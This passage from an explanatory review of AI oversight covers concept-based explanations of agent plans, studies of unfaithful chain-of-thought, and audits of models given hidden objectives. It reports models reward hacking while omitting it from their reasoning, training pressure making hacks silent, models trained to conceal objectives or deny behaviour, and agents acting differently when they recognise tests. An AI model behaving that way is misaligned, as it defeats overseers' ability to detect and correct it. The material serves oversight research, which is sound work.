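Some alternatives work but cost more than the agent's plan. For these, the system looks for the lowest cost of each action when certain concepts are present, and adds up these minimums until the total exceeds the plan's cost. In a modified version of the game, the agent's plan costs 20 and the user suggests attacking the skull. The system explains that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

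The system also calculates a confidence level, because the concept detectors make mistakes and a concept may be present by coincidence. Suppose the detector is perfect and a concept starts with a 50% probability of being a precondition. If the concept is present in 80% of all states, finding it in ten states where the action works raises that probability to only about 90%. If it is present in 20% of all states, finding it in just three states where the action works raises the probability above 99%. This assumes that an irrelevant concept is as common in states where the action works as it is elsewhere.

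In tests on *Montezuma's Revenge* and on variants of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the system found the correct precondition or cost every time. Its lowest confidence in a correct precondition was 0.511, for a very common concept, but it had ruled out every other candidate after about 100 samples. The explanations also helped people solve a Sokoban variant in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. The 23 players given concept-based explanations finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 shown highlighted regions of the screen.

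These results are for games with a known cost for every action. The dispatcher has no such number to sample, so the overseer could sample only its choices. They could give it hundreds of invented deliveries, with the ward full or empty and the lift fast or slow, and see which facts change its route. To infer an objective from these choices, the overseer would still need to assume something about how the dispatcher turns objectives into choices, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. The dispatcher might also behave differently if it recognised that the deliveries were invented.

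Even with known costs, the system's answer could hide the fault. If asked why the robot didn't take the loop, the system would reply that the loop costs at least 14 when the lift is slow. That is already more than 7, so it would explain no further. The overseer should instead ask what crossing the ward costs when patients are asleep and when it is empty. If the two costs are the same, the objective has no penalty for waking patients.

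Another risk is that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily feed the user's confirmation bias, as Sreedharan and colleagues warn. The system can detect when no concept fits, but a wrong concept can fit well if it usually accompanies the right one. If patients in the tests are always asleep at night, "night" and "patients asleep" will fit equally well. Sreedharan and colleagues add in their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a learned system's internal representations may not translate directly into human vocabulary at all.

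### What the agent writes about itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If the dispatcher's reasoning always included the considerations behind its choice, the overseer could check whether it mentioned the patients. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. They also trained models on tasks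 with a flaw that gave high rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These questions may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, whereas a long task may force it to write down intermediate steps. METR found many of o3's cheats by having another model read its transcripts. Newer models may also be more faithful than those of early 2025, but their training can make them less faithful.

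Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. The shortcuts were reward hacks, which earn a high reward without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

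| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions that are typical of reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who counted mentions would have concluded that hacking had fallen, when it had probably increased. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

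Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, which supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease. Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

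Avoiding that penalty may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a different penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from its original outputs. Models trained this way learned to hack while their reasoning described solving the problem properly, probably because honest-sounding reasoning is close to what the original model would have written, so keeping it avoids much of the penalty.

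Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is especially good at this, and that nobody knew when the model was released because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist. Future agents may also show less of their reasoning. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that has this effect.

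An admission in the reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose half of a model's solutions are hacks and its reasoning never mentions hacking when the solution is honest. A solution whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking still has a 10% chance of being a hack using the figures from the start of Google's run, and a 27% chance using those from the end. Similarly, the overseer has a good lead if the dispatcher writes "the patients don't matter here", but learns little about the patients if it writes only about the lift.

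The overseer can also ask the agent directly. This worked with o3, which admitted every time that its plan for the graphics-chip task did not fit the user's intention. But developers can train a model to deny what it is doing, and researchers have used such models to test other ways of detecting the behaviour.

### Looking inside the network

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a secret objective and asked other researchers to find it. Marks's team first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit the other five, which it had seen only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general objective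 of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Some investigators used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many components that often correspond to recognisable ideas. Components linked to descriptions of reward-model biases helped them connect the model's odd habits to one cause.

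For an overseer, "this model tries to please reward models" is a useful objective edit because it explains many surprises at once and predicts new ones. But the experiment doesn't show how well internal evidence works alone, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which included the invented documents. The teams also knew there was something to find, and other researchers had deliberately given the model its objective. An objective that develops by accident may be less distinct.

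*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, gives a less favourable picture of these tools. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a political loyalty, that it does not disclose when asked. An AI investigator tried to identify the behaviours with different sets of tools. Tools that look inside the network sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only question the model, especially ones that use other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well alone helped the investigator little.

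The contrast with the human teams is smaller than it seems, because the team that failed also lacked the training data. Its failure therefore does not show that questioning a model is ineffective. Both studies support using internal evidence to suggest an objective, which the overseer can then test against the agent's behaviour. For the dispatcher, a component that responds to sleeping patients would show that the network represents them, but the overseer would still need to check whether changing the component's activity changes the route.

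### Interpreting what the overseer approves of

The overseer's feedback is also hard to interpret, because people rate what they think the agent did. Lang and Forré (*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, 2025) cite the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. With information about what they believed, the training program could have counted their approval in favour of grasping.

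Lang and Forré describe an agent's behaviour by its features, which are the properties that matter to the person judging it. Each feature has a true strength and a strength that the person believes it has. The person also gives each feature a weight, which is positive if they like it and negative if they don't. Two sums follow:

true value of the behaviour = sum over features of weight × true strength

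feedback = sum over features of weight × believed strength

A human belief model consists of the list of features, the two sets of strengths, and anything already known about the weights. The aim is to work out the true weights from the feedback.

In the main hospital example, the features are the route's cost and whether the trip disturbs patients. Suppose the charge of 8 measures how much the overseer minds disturbing patients, and the overseer rates one trip by each route.

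| Trip | What the overseer believes | Their rating | What happened | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Cost 4, patients disturbed | −12 | Cost 7, patients disturbed | −15 |
| Loop | Cost 10, nobody disturbed | −10 | Cost 14, nobody disturbed | −14 |

A program that matched the ratings to the overseer's beliefs would infer the correct weights, −1 for each unit of cost and −8 for disturbing patients. If it matched them to what happened instead, it would infer a cost weight of −10/14, or about −0.71, from the loop and a disturbance weight of −7 from the ward.

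The error matters if the lift gets slower and the loop costs 16. With the correct weights, the ward is better, scoring −15 against −16 for the loop. The program with the wrong weights would still choose the loop, because it calculates −12 for the ward and about −11.4 for the loop.

The overseer was wrong about the cost of both trips, but their ratings still revealed what they wanted. Lang and Forré prove when this is possible. They call a belief model complete (a sense unrelated to a complete explanation) if the feedback leaves only one possible set of true values. This is guaranteed if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of features that the person believed they saw. In the example, the real ward trip's features equal those of the believed ward trip plus 0.3 times those of the believed loop trip, so its true value is −12 + 0.3 × (−10) = −15. The real loop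 trip's features are 1.4 times those of the believed one, so its true value is −14.

The overseer's beliefs about the trips can be inaccurate, but they must be varied enough for the guarantee to hold. Suppose the overseer thinks the robot is silent and never disturbs anyone. Their ratings of −4 and −10 for the two trips would then fit any weight for disturbing patients. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as every change in the true values that could result from changing the weights without affecting the feedback. If the robot really were silent, the unknown weight would not affect the true values, so the ambiguity would be zero.

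Prior knowledge can also remove ambiguity. If the overseer noticed when the robot disturbed staff, and researchers knew that the overseer minds disturbing patients and staff equally, they could infer the weight for patients from the overseer's ratings of the robot's behaviour around staff.

This describes beliefs more practically than the 2024 work by Lang and colleagues, which assigned a probability to every sequence of events that might have happened. People are unlikely to think that way, and nobody could write out all those probabilities for a realistic task. But the newer theory still assumes that people's ratings are exact sums and that researchers know exactly which features people use and what those people believe about them. An appendix covers choices between behaviours instead of numerical ratings.

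Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a full list of a person's features, so they also ask when an approximate belief model is good enough. An approximate model covers the true one if it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the true model allows. If it is also complete, it can replace the true model. The two models can use different features, as long as weighted sums can translate between them and the translation fits what the person believes. For example, a model that tracks the robot's noise in each ward separately could cover the true model of an overseer who thinks only about total noise.

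For large models, Lang and Forré propose building the covering model by adapting a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind chatbots. They were partly inspired by sparse autoencoders, which also use weighted sums to translate a network's internal activity into human concepts. A program would learn which weights predict people's feedback from their believed features, then use the same weights to evaluate what happened. They call the proposal preliminary and hope others will test it.

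A network with many thousands of features is more likely to cover what a person cares about, but each extra feature adds an unknown weight, so people must give feedback on a wider range of behaviour. The network must also represent what people missed. If a misleading video makes the ball look grasped and the network doesn't represent it as ungrasped, the network will make the same mistake as the people watching. Using the agent itself as the network would be risky if its honesty were in doubt.

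Model reconciliation would correct the overseer's belief about the detour, while Lang and Forré's method accounts for that belief without changing it. An overseer could use both, but the methods need different information. Lang and Forré model what people believe an agent has done, but an overseer who knows that the robot went through the ward and woke three patients may still be wrong about what it is pursuing.

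### What a working procedure would need

Some of the parts needed to apply model reconciliation to a language-model agent already exist, at least for simple tasks or artificial tests.

| Part | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the agent's objective | Symbolic models of games, and audits that find objectives researchers have implanted | A reliable description of an objective that nobody implanted |
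| A shared vocabulary | Programs that recognise a user's concepts and report when none of them fits | A way to notice that the user has left out the concept that matters |
| An estimate of the overseer's beliefs | Language models that infer a missing belief from a conversation | A full estimate of what the overseer thinks the agent is pursuing |
| A test of each edit | Experiments that change an input and see whether the behaviour changes | A standard for when an edit has explained enough |
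| A way to present the edit | Explanations adapted to different users | Evidence that they help people notice a wrong objective |
| A way to interpret the overseer's reaction | Lang and Forré's theory | Their method for large models |

The estimate of the overseer's beliefs might also come from inside the network. According to a survey in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), researchers can extract language models' representations of other people's beliefs, and altering these representations changes how well the models answer questions about false beliefs. The survey finds that these abilities are not yet robust and warns that improving them could make models better at deceiving people.

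The test for a complete explanation would have to change for language-model agents. Checking that the plan is optimal in the overseer's corrected model makes sense if the agent is an optimising planner. But a language model may make different choices in the same situation, and its errors may not follow from any objective. A practical substitute would be to test how well the corrected model predicts the agent's choices in new situations, especially those where the overseer's old and new beliefs lead to different predictions.

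The overseer could test two explanations of the dispatcher's trip through the ward by running the dispatcher 30 times with the lift working and no detour. If the slow lift was the only reason for the trip and the dispatcher gives the patients a weight of 8, it should usually choose the loop, which would have a penalty of 10 compared with 12 for the ward. If it gives the patients no weight, the ward's penalty would be only 4, and it should usually choose the ward. An explanation that passed this test would deserve more trust than one that only matched the dispatcher's written reasons, though the overseer would need further tests to rule out other objectives that predict the same choices.

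In some settings, the overseer can avoid most of these problems by keeping the planner separate from the language model. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a system in which a language model turns a plain-language task description into input for an ordinary planning program. The planner finds the plan, and a language model explains it. COMPASS estimates the user's attention and understanding, and uses these estimates to adjust the explanation's tone, structure and level of detail. Vázquez and colleagues tried it on construction and farming tasks and ran a study with 32 people, which they describe as giving initial insights.

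COMPASS does not look for false beliefs about the planner's objective, but its design would make them easier to find. The planner's input is a file that an expert can review before the system uses it. If the hospital's dispatcher worked this way and the language model left the penalty for disturbing patients out of the file, the 2017 method could find the omission by comparing the file with the overseer's beliefs. The design suits deliveries, where a planner can handle the whole decision, but it is much less useful for an agent that writes software or answers open-ended questions, because the language model makes most of those decisions itself.
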